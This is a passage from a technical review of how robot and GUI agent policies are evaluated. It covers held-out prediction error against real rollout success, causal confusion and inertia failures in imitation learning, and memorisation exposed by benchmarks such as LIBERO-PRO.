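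This reversal comes from only five entries, two of which are versions of the same policy, so it doesn't establish a general rule. A random ordering would give a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in 12. ACT's error also covers 100 steps, while Diffusion Policy's covers 24. Actions further ahead are harder to predict, so ACT would tend to have the higher error even if both policies were equally good at the task.

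SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison because both errors cover 50 steps. At 200 demonstrations, the errors were 4.98 and 5.11, mostly in degrees of joint rotation, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Among rollouts in which the arm started moving, the success rates were 71% and 73%. The similar errors were therefore consistent with how well the models performed once the arm was moving, but they did not reflect how often SmolVLA failed to start.

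Even the rollouts compare particular training recipes rather than model families. Cowling trained one version of π0.5, excluded from the error analysis, by adjusting 0.07% of the model's weights instead of 17%. That version succeeded in 4 of 110 rollouts, which could have led someone to conclude that π0.5 doesn't work on this arm.

The study covers one task on one arm, in a room about half as bright as it was during the recordings. It shows that held-out error can be a very poor predictor of success, but not how often this happens on other robots.

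### The arm that never starts

The most common failure was an arm that stayed at rest for the full 30 seconds. This happened in 106 of 110 rollouts of the Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings and in 94 of 200 SmolVLA rollouts, but never with ACT or π0.5. The motors worked, but the policies were sending commands to stay near the starting position.

The arm eventually moves in every demonstration, so no recording shows it staying still indefinitely. In a held-out test, a policy that predicts no movement still receives the later frames, in which the operator's arm is already reaching for the ball, and it may predict the rest of the reach very well. On the robot, predicting no movement leads to another observation of a still arm, and the policy can predict no movement again.

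A policy that holds still also scores well on the idle openings. Suppose a recording of average length, 514 frames, begins with the typical 84-frame pause, and the evaluation compares the next 24 steps, as it does for Diffusion Policy. For about the first 60 frames, predicting no movement is correct. For the other 24 frames of the pause, that prediction misses only the start of the operator's movement. Cowling's claim that none of these frames penalises an idle policy is therefore slightly overstated, but the frames that do penalise it make up less than 5% of the recording.

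Copying the pause can't be the whole explanation, however. If the 84 idle frames look alike, a policy that matched the operator's timing would start moving in about 29% of its 24-step predictions. After ten predictions, or eight seconds, it would still be at rest only about 3% of the time. Diffusion Policy was at rest after 30 seconds in 96% of rollouts. This resembles the inertia problem in driving, where a stopped car fails to start moving again.

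Cowling tested the role of the pause by cutting it from the training recordings. Across four matched combinations of demonstrations and seed, Diffusion Policy's successes rose from 2 in 40 rollouts (5%) to 34 in 70 (49%). The policy trained on trimmed recordings scored slightly worse on its own held-out recordings. The scores aren't directly comparable, because trimming also removed easy frames from the test, but they gave no indication of such a large improvement in success.

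The trimmed and untrimmed policies ran on different days, so Cowling also retrained one untrimmed policy and tested it alongside the trimmed ones. It failed to start in 9 of 10 rollouts, which makes a change in the robot an unlikely explanation. But the pause doesn't always cause the failure, since two other retrained untrimmed policies started in 12 of 20 rollouts. Five untrimmed checkpoints also started more often in brighter light, in 16 of 50 rollouts compared with 2 of 50 in the usual dim light.

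Cowling suggests that chunk length may explain which policies freeze, since Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA use chunks shorter than the typical pause and ACT uses longer ones. π0.5 doesn't fit this explanation, because its chunks are as short as SmolVLA's but it never froze.

For SmolVLA, prediction error correlated more strongly with success when Cowling counted only rollouts in which the arm started (−0.81, compared with −0.68 for all rollouts). It correlated only weakly with how often the arm started (−0.18). The −0.81 correlation still comes from policies with different amounts of data, so it doesn't show that one could use error to choose between seeds that all start.

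### Following one training run

The choice between held-out loss and held-out action error for tracking a training run matters a great deal for Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA. Cowling scored 700 checkpoints from 70 training runs. At every dataset size, the held-out loss of these two policies was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training, and then rose to between 2 and 5.3 times that value. Their held-out action error mostly stayed level when they were trained on few demonstrations and fell when they were trained on many, by up to 29% for Diffusion Policy and 12% for SmolVLA.

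The loss for these policies measures how well the network repairs noisy actions, not how good its final output is. Cowling attributes the rise to the network pulling noisy actions strongly towards memorised ones after long training on a fixed set of demonstrations. A held-out action is usually close to a memorised one but not identical, and that small difference can greatly increase the loss.

The mathematics of flow matching, which SmolVLA uses, shows why. In a mixture made of a share $\tau$ of the demonstrated action $A$ and $1-\tau$ of noise, the network's predicted velocity implies some clean action $\hat A$. The error in the velocity is

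$$\frac{\hat A - A}{1-\tau}$$

When there is little noise left, the denominator is small and even a slight miss produces a large loss.

Suppose the held-out action is 0.46 and the most similar training action is 0.50. Early in training, the network has learned only that actions in this situation are spread around 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Later it has memorised 0.50 exactly. A perfect calculation for these two networks gives:

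| | Early network | Later network |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of generated actions | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Loss when half the mixture is noise | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Loss when 2% of the mixture is noise | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The later network generates much better actions. But when it denoises a held-out action with only 2% noise, an error of 0.04 in the action becomes a velocity error of 2, for a squared loss of 4. The early network has a lower loss at this noise level because it barely changes a nearly clean action. If the average includes enough lightly noised actions, the later network has the higher loss overall. The same effect occurs in Diffusion Policy, which predicts the noise.

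Stopping each Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run at its lowest held-out loss would have ended it after 10% of training, when action error was up to 41% higher than at the end. ACT's loss doesn't conflict with action error in this way, because it already measures errors in the actions.

Something similar may have happened in robomimic, where the policies trained on human demonstrations output a probability distribution made of several bell curves. If one curve narrows to a standard deviation of 0.01, the log loss is 8 higher for a held-out action 0.04 from its centre than for one at the centre, even though a robot might carry out both in almost the same way.

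Held-out action error is therefore a more plausible guide to when to stop training. ACT's error had nearly levelled off after 20% to 40% of training, while Diffusion Policy's was still falling at the end of training on 100 or 200 demonstrations. But Cowling ran only the final checkpoints on the robot, so these curves don't show whether success levelled off at the same time. In a simulated experiment by Barannikov (2024), ACT's validation loss changed by only 2% while its success rate rose by over 15%.

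### Scoring only the decisive moments

Averaging prediction error over a whole demonstration gives most of the weight to movements that may hardly affect the outcome. Suppose a demonstration of moving a bottle has 100 frames, ten of which contain the grasp. One policy has an error of 0.01 during the grasp and 0.10 elsewhere, because it lifts the bottle higher than the demonstrator did. Its average error is 0.091. A second policy has an error of 0.05 throughout, so its average is lower, but its larger error during the grasp may cause it to miss the bottle.

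Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, developed a score that works like this:

1. A vision-language model goes through each held-out video and marks the critical stretches, such as contact with an object, precise movement near a target, and visibly difficult or risky handling.
2. The policy predicts actions for those stretches. The software combines overlapping predictions in the same way as when the robot runs.
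3. The software compares the predicted and demonstrated actions, allowing small differences in timing.
4. The score is the median squared error over the critical frames.

The test of the new score used 27 checkpoints in simulation, 49 tasks and about 10,000 demonstrations. The score's rank correlation with success was −0.87, compared with −0.61 for plain squared error. The checkpoint with the lowest plain error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below that of the best checkpoint, which the new score correctly ranked first. Measuring plain error only on the critical stretches, without the other adjustments, improved its correlation to −0.78.

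The overall figure combines several uses, and the breakdown is more informative. Some of the 27 checkpoints appear in more than one row:

| What varied | Checkpoints | Plain error | Critical Interval MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Amount of data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 |
| Model architecture | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Fine-tuning method | 6 | −0.77 | −0.94 |
| Size of the action-producing network | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
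| Vision-language backbone | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

Plain error ranked the checkpoints from one training run perfectly by success, which supports using action error to follow a run. It failed when the amount of data varied, because models trained on more data tended to have both higher error and higher success. Huang and colleagues attribute such failures to movements that don't affect the task. Their evidence on architectures is encouraging but thin, because they compared only three models, and a random ordering of three would be perfect one time in six. They didn't test different seeds.

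The real-robot experiments tested diffusion policies on four tasks, with unfamiliar objects and, separately, in unfamiliar places, making eight comparisons. Each comparison involved four policies trained on different amounts of varied data. The new score's rank correlation was better than plain error's in five comparisons, equal in two and worse in one. It was weakest for unplugging a plug, where neither score ranked the policies correctly in new places. For that task and for towel folding, different people recorded the training data and the held-out demonstrations, so part of the error may have come from differences in personal style.

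With 25 or more demonstrations in Cowling's task, π0.5 got the ball between the gripper's jaws in 37 or 38 of every 40 rollouts, but carried it in only 28 to 31. Measuring error in critical intervals such as the grasp should reveal more about these failures than measuring it on the way to the ball. The method probably wouldn't detect an arm that never starts moving, since it discards the idle opening and tests the policy from frames in which the demonstrator has already reached the critical moment.

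Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their score can penalise a valid approach that no demonstrator used, and that it is less suitable for long tasks that need planning or memory. They recommend it for comparing similar models during development, not as a replacement for rollouts.

### Scoring a plan instead of an action

Another option is to stop judging predictions by whether they match the demonstrated action. In *VRBench* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model receives three images of a scene, an instruction and the robot's starting position. It plans the whole task in advance as 36 gripper positions and specifies when the gripper should open, close or make contact.

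Software then checks the plan's geometry. To move a pan into a sink, for example, the gripper has to close at an acceptable place on the handle before it opens over the sink. A stage scores zero if the plan fails an earlier stage that it depends on. The software also reconstructs the arm's joint movements to check whether the arm can follow the path without hitting anything. Any path that meets the conditions can earn full marks, so a model doesn't lose points for departing from one person's route.

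Chen and colleagues scored nine models offline and ran six of them in simulation on the same 50 tasks:

| Model | Offline score, out of 100 | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 58% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.8 | 54% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46.3 | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 34.6 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.3 | 32% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.5 | 28% |

The six models compared rank in the same order by offline score and by success on robots, which would happen by chance one time in 720. But six is a small sample, and it excludes Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the highest offline score. On individual tasks where one model succeeded and another failed, the successful model had the higher offline score 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

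In the simulated runs, the models gave instructions to a shared π0.5 policy, which moved the robot, and could revise those instructions as the task went on. On its own, that policy completed 21 of the 50 tasks, including 13 of the 14 that Luna completed. Luna's offline plan for moving an onion from a plate to a pan scored 0.6, yet the run succeeded. Astra's plan for putting cake in a mixer bowl scored 99.6, but the cake slipped from the gripper, and a plan made in advance can't show how a system will respond to a slip.

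VRBench is therefore evidence that an offline test can rank models that plan for robots, in about a tenth of the time per task. It doesn't show that distance from a demonstrator's action can rank them, and it doesn't test whether a policy such as Diffusion Policy will start moving.

### A power law in pretraining data

The most favorable evidence that prediction error tracks success on robots comes from Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025). It describes robot models pretrained on up to 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects, whereas Cowling's largest training set lasted less than an hour.

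The company pretrained models on different amounts of this data, then fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining lowered next-action error on held-out data in all 16. For a given task and amount of fine-tuning, the error approximately followed a power law:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$D$ is the number of recorded movements used in pretraining, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by $2^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, doubling the data would reduce the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it predicts an error close to zero with enough data, but people do the same task in slightly different ways, so even the best possible predictor would still make some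 errors.

Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more pretraining, while those with 6 and 7 billion continued to improve.

Generalist AI also tested the models on real robots, with evaluators who didn't know which model they were judging. When the models had only 5.6 hours of task-specific data, average success rose with the amount of pretraining data. The best results, with success rates of up to 99%, came from combining the full pretraining dataset with more than 550 hours of task-specific data. All of this evidence comes from the company that built the models. The robot results also compare average success across different amounts of pretraining data, which is a weaker test than checking whether each model's error predicts its success.

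The results are consistent with Cowling's. ACT's error also fell by 40% as its demonstrations increased from 12 to 200, while its success rose from 3% to 88%. In both cases, more data came with lower error and more success. Cowling's objection is that error added no information about success once the number of demonstrations was known. Generalist AI's main comparison can't test that because it also varies the amount of data. A direct test would compare the robot success of models pretrained on equal amounts of data but with different errors.

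Generalist AI compares eight pretraining datasets that differ in who collected them and how. On tasks requiring dexterity, the highest prediction error was only about 5% above the lowest. The company also uses reverse KL divergence, which penalises a policy for producing actions far from the demonstrated ones but less so for leaving out some of the ways people act. On practical workplace tasks, the dataset with the highest prediction error had the lowest reverse KL. The company reports that models low on both measures tend to do better after fine-tuning on demonstrations, whereas a high prediction error combined with a low reverse KL can help in later reinforcement learning.

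A company could still use the power law to estimate how much pretraining data it needs to reach a given error, or to decide whether to spend money on general data or on demonstrations of the customer's task. It would need rollouts to convert that error into a success rate. In Cowling's experiment, π0.5's held-out error kept falling after the first 25 demonstrations, but the robot still failed to deliver the ball more than a quarter of the time.

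## Correct actions chosen for the wrong reasons

A driver brakes because a pedestrian steps into the road, and braking turns on a dashboard light. A policy trained on recordings of this driver can learn to brake whenever the light is on. Nearly all its predictions will match the driver's recorded actions. But when the policy controls the car, the light stays off until it brakes, so if it relies on the light, it won't start braking for a pedestrian.

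The light is a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the demonstrated action but doesn't cause it. An ordinary error shows up as a wrong prediction on held-out recordings, but reliance on a shortcut may not. Shortcuts also differ from accumulating error, which begins when a mistake takes the policy into an unfamiliar situation, because they can make a policy fail in situations the recordings cover well. The pedestrian is also visible, unlike the prize in the two-box example.

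### More input, worse driving

The brake light example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). One model receives an image of the windshield and dashboard, and another receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both reach a low training loss, but only the second model, which has less information, drives well.

Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames. The driver brakes ten times, for 20 frames each time, and the light follows the brake by one frame.

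| Pedestrian in the way | Brake light | Frames | Driver | Policy that follows the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | 790 | Doesn't brake | Doesn't brake |
| Yes | On | 190 | Brakes | Brakes |
| Yes | Off | 10 | Brakes | Doesn't brake |
| No | On | 10 | Doesn't brake | Brakes |

The policy that follows the light is right on 98% of frames. A policy that responds to pedestrians but starts and stops braking two frames late is wrong on 40 frames, so it scores 96%. On the road, the second policy brakes slightly late, but the first never brakes, because the light is off at the start of the journey and comes on only when the policy brakes.

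Behaviour cloning learns $p(A \mid X)$, the probability of the driver's action $A$ given the inputs $X$ in the recordings. To cope with its own effects on those inputs, a policy needs

$$p(A \mid do(X))$$

which is what the driver would do if somebody set the inputs by hand. If a mechanic rewired the light to stay on, the driver would carry on as before. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a policy can get these probabilities right only by learning which inputs cause the action.

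They tested the effect by adding the previous action to the input in several simulated tasks. In Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the policy with this number had a lower loss on held-out play but did worse in the game. They also reproduced results from an earlier study of simulated driving by Wang and colleagues. Giving the policy the car's past positions lowered its perplexity on held-out driving from 0.989 to 0.834 but raised average collisions from 3.4 to 6.5.

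One remedy is to train a single network to work with any subset of its inputs hidden. Researchers then choose which inputs to hide, either by letting versions with different inputs hidden act and keeping the one that earns the most reward, or by asking an expert about situations in which the versions disagree.

### Repeating the last action

Several studies had found that driving policies drove worse when given several recent images instead of one, even though a single image doesn't show how fast other cars are moving. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, traced this to policies that work out the demonstrator's previous action from the images and repeat it.

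In their example, a car waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. Suppose the recording has 150 frames of braking followed by 150 frames of accelerating. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action is wrong only on the frame where the driver switches, so it scores 99.7%. A policy that responds to the traffic light three frames later than the driver scores 99.0%. When each policy controls the car, the one that responds to the light drives off a tenth of a second late (at 30 frames a second). The one that repeats the last action stays at the light because it is now copying its own braking.

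The longer history also improves predictions on held-out demonstrations, so this isn't overfitting in the usual sense. It resembles the low loss a model can get by copying binned movement tokens, but a better tokenizer wouldn't remove it, because the driver's actions themselves repeat.

Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated control tasks. They trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine actions alone. In every task, the cloned policies' actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a simulated humanoid, the network's squared error was 0.018 on the clone's actions and 0.693 on the expert's. The more predictable a clone was compared with its expert, the worse it tended to perform. In the cheetah running task, some clones never started to move.

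One way to discourage a policy from copying its previous action is to train a second network to recover that action from the policy's internal representation, and to train the policy to prevent this. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove most of the information about the next one, since the two are usually similar. The method therefore also gives the second network the correct next action, so that training pushes the policy to remove only information about the past that the next action doesn't already contain.

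A GUI agent with its past actions in its history can copy them without having to infer them. It is probably less prone to copying, though, because consecutive taps usually differ, although scrolling and waiting often repeat.

### A stopped car stays stopped

A policy can also get stuck when its input includes no history. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) gave their policy one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "take the next right". In the recordings used for training, a stopped car is nearly always still stopped in the next frame, so the policy can learn to keep a stopped car from moving. They call this the inertia problem.

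Suppose the car waits 20 seconds at each red light, recorded at ten frames a second, and the driver pulls away on the last of these 200 frames, as soon as the light turns green. A policy that predicts "stay" whenever the car's speed is zero is right on 99.5% of these frames, while one that relies only on the light and reads its colour correctly on 98% of frames is right on only 98%.

Combining the two cues doesn't solve the problem. Over 100 stops, the policy classifies the light as green on 98 of the 100 frames where the driver pulled away, but also on 398 of the 19,900 frames where the light was red. The driver therefore accelerated in only 20% of the stopped frames classified as green, so the best single prediction is still to stay stopped. Codevilla and colleagues trained their policy on absolute error, which favours the median, and the median here is no throttle.

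In the recordings, a stopped car faces a green light for one frame. When the policy is driving, the car can stay stopped until the light turns red again, because the same input produces the same output each time. The robot arm that never starts may have a similar cause.

Codevilla and colleagues tested policies in a driving simulator and counted a failure as inertia if the car used no throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures grew as they increased the training data from 2 hours to 100, and most of their best results came from only 10 hours. They partly fixed the problem by making the network also predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual evidence such as free road ahead. In a new town with new weather, this raised success from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars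 still got stuck.

### Is this one problem?

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) groups copying, inertia and indifference to instructions into one family, but notes that an earlier work rejected causal confusion as the explanation and attributed the problem to distribution shift driven by feedback. The two explanations overlap. For example, relying on the brake light as a cue is harmless while the driver controls the brake, but becomes harmful when the policy's own actions determine whether the light comes on.

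The explanation affects the remedy. Someone who blames distribution shift would collect expert actions in the situations the policy reaches, as DAgger does, while someone who blames the cue would try to identify and hide it. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) does the latter by changing the system's starting state, without consulting an expert again. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, none of the specialised fixes has been shown to work on another problem in the same family.

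### When the test repeats the training scenes

Letting the car drive exposed all three failures, but a closed-loop test can miss a shortcut if it uses the training scenes. LIBERO, the usual simulated benchmark for robot VLAs, has 40 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that each test keeps the instruction, objects, background and goal of a training task and changes only the starting positions, by amounts too small to notice. A policy that repeats a recorded movement can therefore finish the task, so the shortcut inflates the success rate as well as the prediction score.

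Zhou and colleagues changed these scenes in ways that should have changed the policy's behaviour. The original instruction was to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the robot reached for the place where it usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot still reached for the dressing.

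They then measured success under five kinds of change. The table shows leaderboard results, in per cent, averaged over LIBERO's four suites for three models that all succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks.

| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the objects | 93 | 91 | 96 |
| Wording of the instruction | 97 | 91 | 96 |
| Surroundings | 68 | 39 | 53 |
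| Positions of the objects | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| The task itself | 0 | 0 | 1 |

OpenVLA copes well with changes that leave the correct movement the same, but not at all with changes that require a different one. Its overall average of 52% obscures this difference.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models rely on "rote memorization". The results for π0.5 fit this less well. In one suite, it succeeded in 38% of attempts under position changes, while OpenVLA and π0 scored 0. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) also tested π0.5 with the target object moved by set distances. It succeeded about 91% of the time at 7 cm, 60% at 14 cm, 9% at 28 cm and 0% at 35 cm. A policy that only replayed a recorded path should miss an object 14 cm away, so π0.5 must make some use of the object's position. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a follow-up from Zhou's group, makes the weaker claim that the failures don't by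 themselves establish memorisation.

### Which instruction did the robot receive?

The robot may score near zero on changed tasks simply because it never receives the new instruction. Singh and Kanjilal found that LIBERO-PRO's software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes. With the usual test programs, the robot carries out the old instruction and fails because the software checks for the new goal. The test of reworded instructions would also use the original wording.

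They couldn't determine which instruction each published result used, but they cite an independent test in which π0.5's success on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26% when it received the new instruction. That figure comes from a discussion thread, but *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar 25.3% for the same model. Even with the new instruction, a drop from 97% to about 26% is severe. The uncertainty doesn't affect the position results, because the instruction is supposed to stay the same in those tests.

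### How far newer models have come

Liang and colleagues compare many 2026 models on LIBERO, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, with changes to the camera, lighting, background, image noise, wording, layout and the robot's starting pose. All the policies below learned the tasks only from the standard demonstrations. The figures are success rates in per cent.

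| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | PRO, positions | PRO, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 84.4 | 28.2 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 82.2 | 0.9 | 22.9 |
| Flex-π | 98.5 | 88.6 | 11.8 | 5.0 |
| OpenWAM-α | 99.3 | 69.2 | 23.7 | 23.6 |
| CogACT2 | 99.4 | 94.6 | 32.7 | 33.5 |

CogACT2, Liang and colleagues' own model, has nearly closed the gap on LIBERO-Plus but still fails two-thirds of the time when objects move or the task changes. LIBERO-Plus is easier for these models, probably because most of its changes affect how the scene looks and leave the recorded movement roughly correct. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports the same contrast for another new model, which scored 98.4% on the standard tasks, 8.8% when positions changed and 5.0% when the task changed.

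*LIBERO-Pro2.0* adds disturbances in the middle of a task, such as moving the object while the robot is reaching for it. These reduced success by an average of 26.5 percentage points across 17 policies and changed how the policies ranked. Fast-WAM succeeded more often than π0.5 in undisturbed scenes (97.8% vs. 93.3%) but less often in disturbed ones (70.1% vs. 73.8%).

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies with 22 disturbances, including blurred images, delayed commands and noisy readings of the arm's position. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Some of that loss is hard to attribute to the disturbances. TBD-VLA, for example, lost about a third of its success under the mildest motion blur and hardly any more as the blur got stronger.

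### Blaming the model or the training

VLAs may be capable of more than these tests suggest. If every demonstration of a task has the salad dressing in almost the same place, a policy can fit the data by learning to reach for that place, without learning to locate the bottle. On this view, the failures come more from the narrow demonstrations used for fine-tuning than from the type of model.

Singh and Kanjilal's results support this. They moved and rotated the objects in LIBERO's demonstrations, adapted the recorded movements to the new positions, and kept the 132,610 simulated recordings that still completed the task. Their policy, RageVLA, is about a sixteenth the size of π0.5 but succeeded in 59% of attempts with changed positions and 52% with changed tasks. But RageVLA also receives a list of objects and their positions, and Singh and Kanjilal didn't test the effects of the data and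 the list separately. The new training layouts also cover the whole table, so moved objects are no longer unfamiliar to the policy.

Broad pretraining doesn't seem to be enough. CogACT2 was trained on 9,844 hours of robot recordings before fine-tuning and still did poorly when positions changed. But π0 and π0.5 differ a lot even when fine-tuned on the same LIBERO tasks, so the fine-tuning data can't be the only cause.

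Another approach is to avoid demonstrations. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a general reasoning model on LIBERO by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for finishing the task. It succeeded on 74.4% of the standard tasks, far below π0.5. It scored 57.5% with positions swapped and 57.4% on new tasks in familiar scenes. Tang and colleagues compare the 57.4% with 0.75% for π0.5, but they took that figure from LIBERO-PRO's published results, so the 25% to 26% from the other tests is a fairer comparison. Their model still leads that range by more than 30 points.

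Practice alone probably doesn't explain this lead. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports that a VLA scored 18% on changed positions and 21% on changed tasks after extra closed-loop training on the standard LIBERO tasks. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a policy scored 0% on five tasks with swapped objects both before and after reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues' model didn't start from robot demonstrations, but it is also much larger than π0.5 and reasons at length before every move. Cutting its reasoning to less than a third reduced its success on LIBERO from 74.4% to 21.9%.

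### The same picture with a different instruction

If a scene always comes with the same instruction in training, a policy can ignore the instruction. Liang and colleagues built the RoboTwin-Instr benchmark to detect this. Within each group of tests, only the instruction changes, while the first image and the robot's starting position stay the same, so the policy can't infer the task from the scene.

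CogACT2 succeeded every time it was told to press or lift a stapler. But when told to stack red, green and blue blocks in a particular order, the nine policies tested succeeded only 5.8% to 14.2% of the time. There are six possible orders, so a policy that always stacked the blocks in the same order could succeed up to 16.7% of the time. The results are therefore no evidence that any of the policies follow the requested order, although some of the failures may have happened because a policy dropped a block.

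Policies can also be too sensitive to the text of their instructions. Chen and colleagues added competing content to otherwise valid instructions. OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% of its normal success and AVA-VLA did almost as badly, while the other five policies kept roughly 60% to 73%. OpenVLA-OFT evidently responds to the text, but its responses break down when the text contains extra content.

### Changing one input

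Developers could run similar tests on GUI agents. In the alarm task, they could swap the plus button with another icon and see whether the agent clicks the button or its old position. Ordinary recordings can't show whether the agent relies on the button's appearance or its position if the two always go together. Developers could also ask for an alarm sound that the phone doesn't have. An agent that understands the request should report the problem instead of choosing another sound and declaring success.

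Singh and Kanjilal ran a more direct test on RageVLA, changing the list of object positions it receives but not the camera images. Each result comes from 200 attempts in the suite of tasks that involve putting objects in a basket.

| List of object positions | Original layouts | Objects swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Removed | 96.5% | 69% |
| Assigned to the wrong objects | 21.5% | 3% |

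In the original layouts, the policy does equally well with the correct list and with no list, so its success rate does not show whether it uses the list. Giving it wrong positions shows that it does, because it follows them even when the images contradict them and a memorised movement would have worked. When the list is missing, it can fall back on the cameras because Singh and Kanjilal randomly removed inputs during training.

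This test covers only the cue that was changed. RageVLA's training didn't vary the objects' colours or textures, and when those changed in LIBERO's longer tasks, the model succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 92% for π0.5.

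## What a test of task competence has to include

In Singh and Kanjilal's tests on the basket tasks, RageVLA succeeded in between 3% and 96.5% of attempts, depending on what they changed. A single success rate therefore doesn't show what a policy can do. Task competence means reaching the stated goal reliably, across varied starting conditions, through the policy's own actions. It includes recovering from mistakes, stopping at the right time, and declining impossible tasks.

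An offline score can detect some of this if the recordings contain the right examples:

| Part of competence | Example | Could an offline score detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | The alarm rings at 6:00 on Saturday | Partly. Matching every step is good evidence, but a mismatch may be another valid route |
| Reliability | The agent sets the alarm every time, not seven times in ten | Partly. Repeated predictions on one screen show how much the choice varies, but not whether that causes failures |
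| Varied starting conditions | The Clock app opens on the timer, or the phone is in Spanish | Yes, for conditions that someone recorded |
| Coping with its own effects | The gripper nudges the ball, which rolls away | No. The next image still comes from the recording |
| Recovery | The agent opens the wrong tab and goes back | Only if the demonstrators made and corrected mistakes |
| Stopping | The agent finishes once the alarm is on, and not before | Partly. The recordings show when the demonstrator had finished, not whether the agent has |
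| Declining | The user wants a table at a restaurant that has closed | Yes, if the test includes impossible requests and accepts a refusal |

Measuring reliability requires repeated attempts at the same task. Suppose two agents both average 70% over ten tasks. One always completes the same seven tasks, and the other completes each task seven times in ten. If both try every task three times, the first completes seven tasks on all three attempts, and the second completes only three or four (0.7³ is 0.34). The first agent is also easier to work with, because its user can learn which tasks to give it.

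### Inspecting the result

In OSWorld's desktop tasks and AndroidWorld's phone tasks, the agent operates a working system, and a script then checks the final state. After a spreadsheet task, for instance, the script might compare the cells in the saved file with the expected values. The agent gets the same score whether it used a menu or a keyboard shortcut, if the resulting file is the same.

Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *EgoUseBench*, set out a check of this kind for tasks on local copies of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. Let $x_T$ be the state of the website when the attempt ends and $\mathcal{G}$ the set of acceptable final states. The attempt succeeds if

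$$N(x_T) = N(g) \quad \text{for some } g \in \mathcal{G}$$

where $N$ removes differences that don't matter, such as the order of items in a cart. In one task, the user asks for tortillas and later for a spread as well. The cart has to end up with both, in the right quantities, and nothing else. The agent can add the wrong tortillas first, as long as it replaces them before it finishes.

This avoids penalizing a valid detour, but someone still has to list the acceptable states correctly. Two reviewers independently examined 40 of the tasks, and both accepted only 90% of them.

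Six models averaged 86.1% when they had a complete written instruction. The average fell to 64.2% when they had to work out part of the request from first-person video of the user's surroundings, and to 63.4% when the video or the request could change during the task. Most of the drop seems to come from interpreting the video, not from the changes. But the models had more trouble when new footage invalidated a choice they had already made than when it first revealed what the user wanted.

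### Live websites and real robots

A script is harder to maintain for live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web and found that 47% could no longer be completed or had outdated reference solutions. Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. At least two people judge each attempt from the screenshots and actions, and a third settles disagreements.

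WebJudge is an automatic judge that uses a language model. The model first lists the task's requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then scores every screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps the relevant ones. Finally, it uses those screenshots, the requirements and the list of actions to decide whether the attempt succeeded.

For robots, SIMPLER runs policies trained on real-robot data in simulated copies of the real setups, with the visuals and the arm's response matched as closely as possible. The aim is to rank policies as a real test would. One measure of this is the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, researchers find the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, take the largest gap in real performance, and average these gaps over all policies. Swapping two policies with real success rates of 60% and 20% therefore counts as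 a much larger error than swapping two at 60% and 58%.

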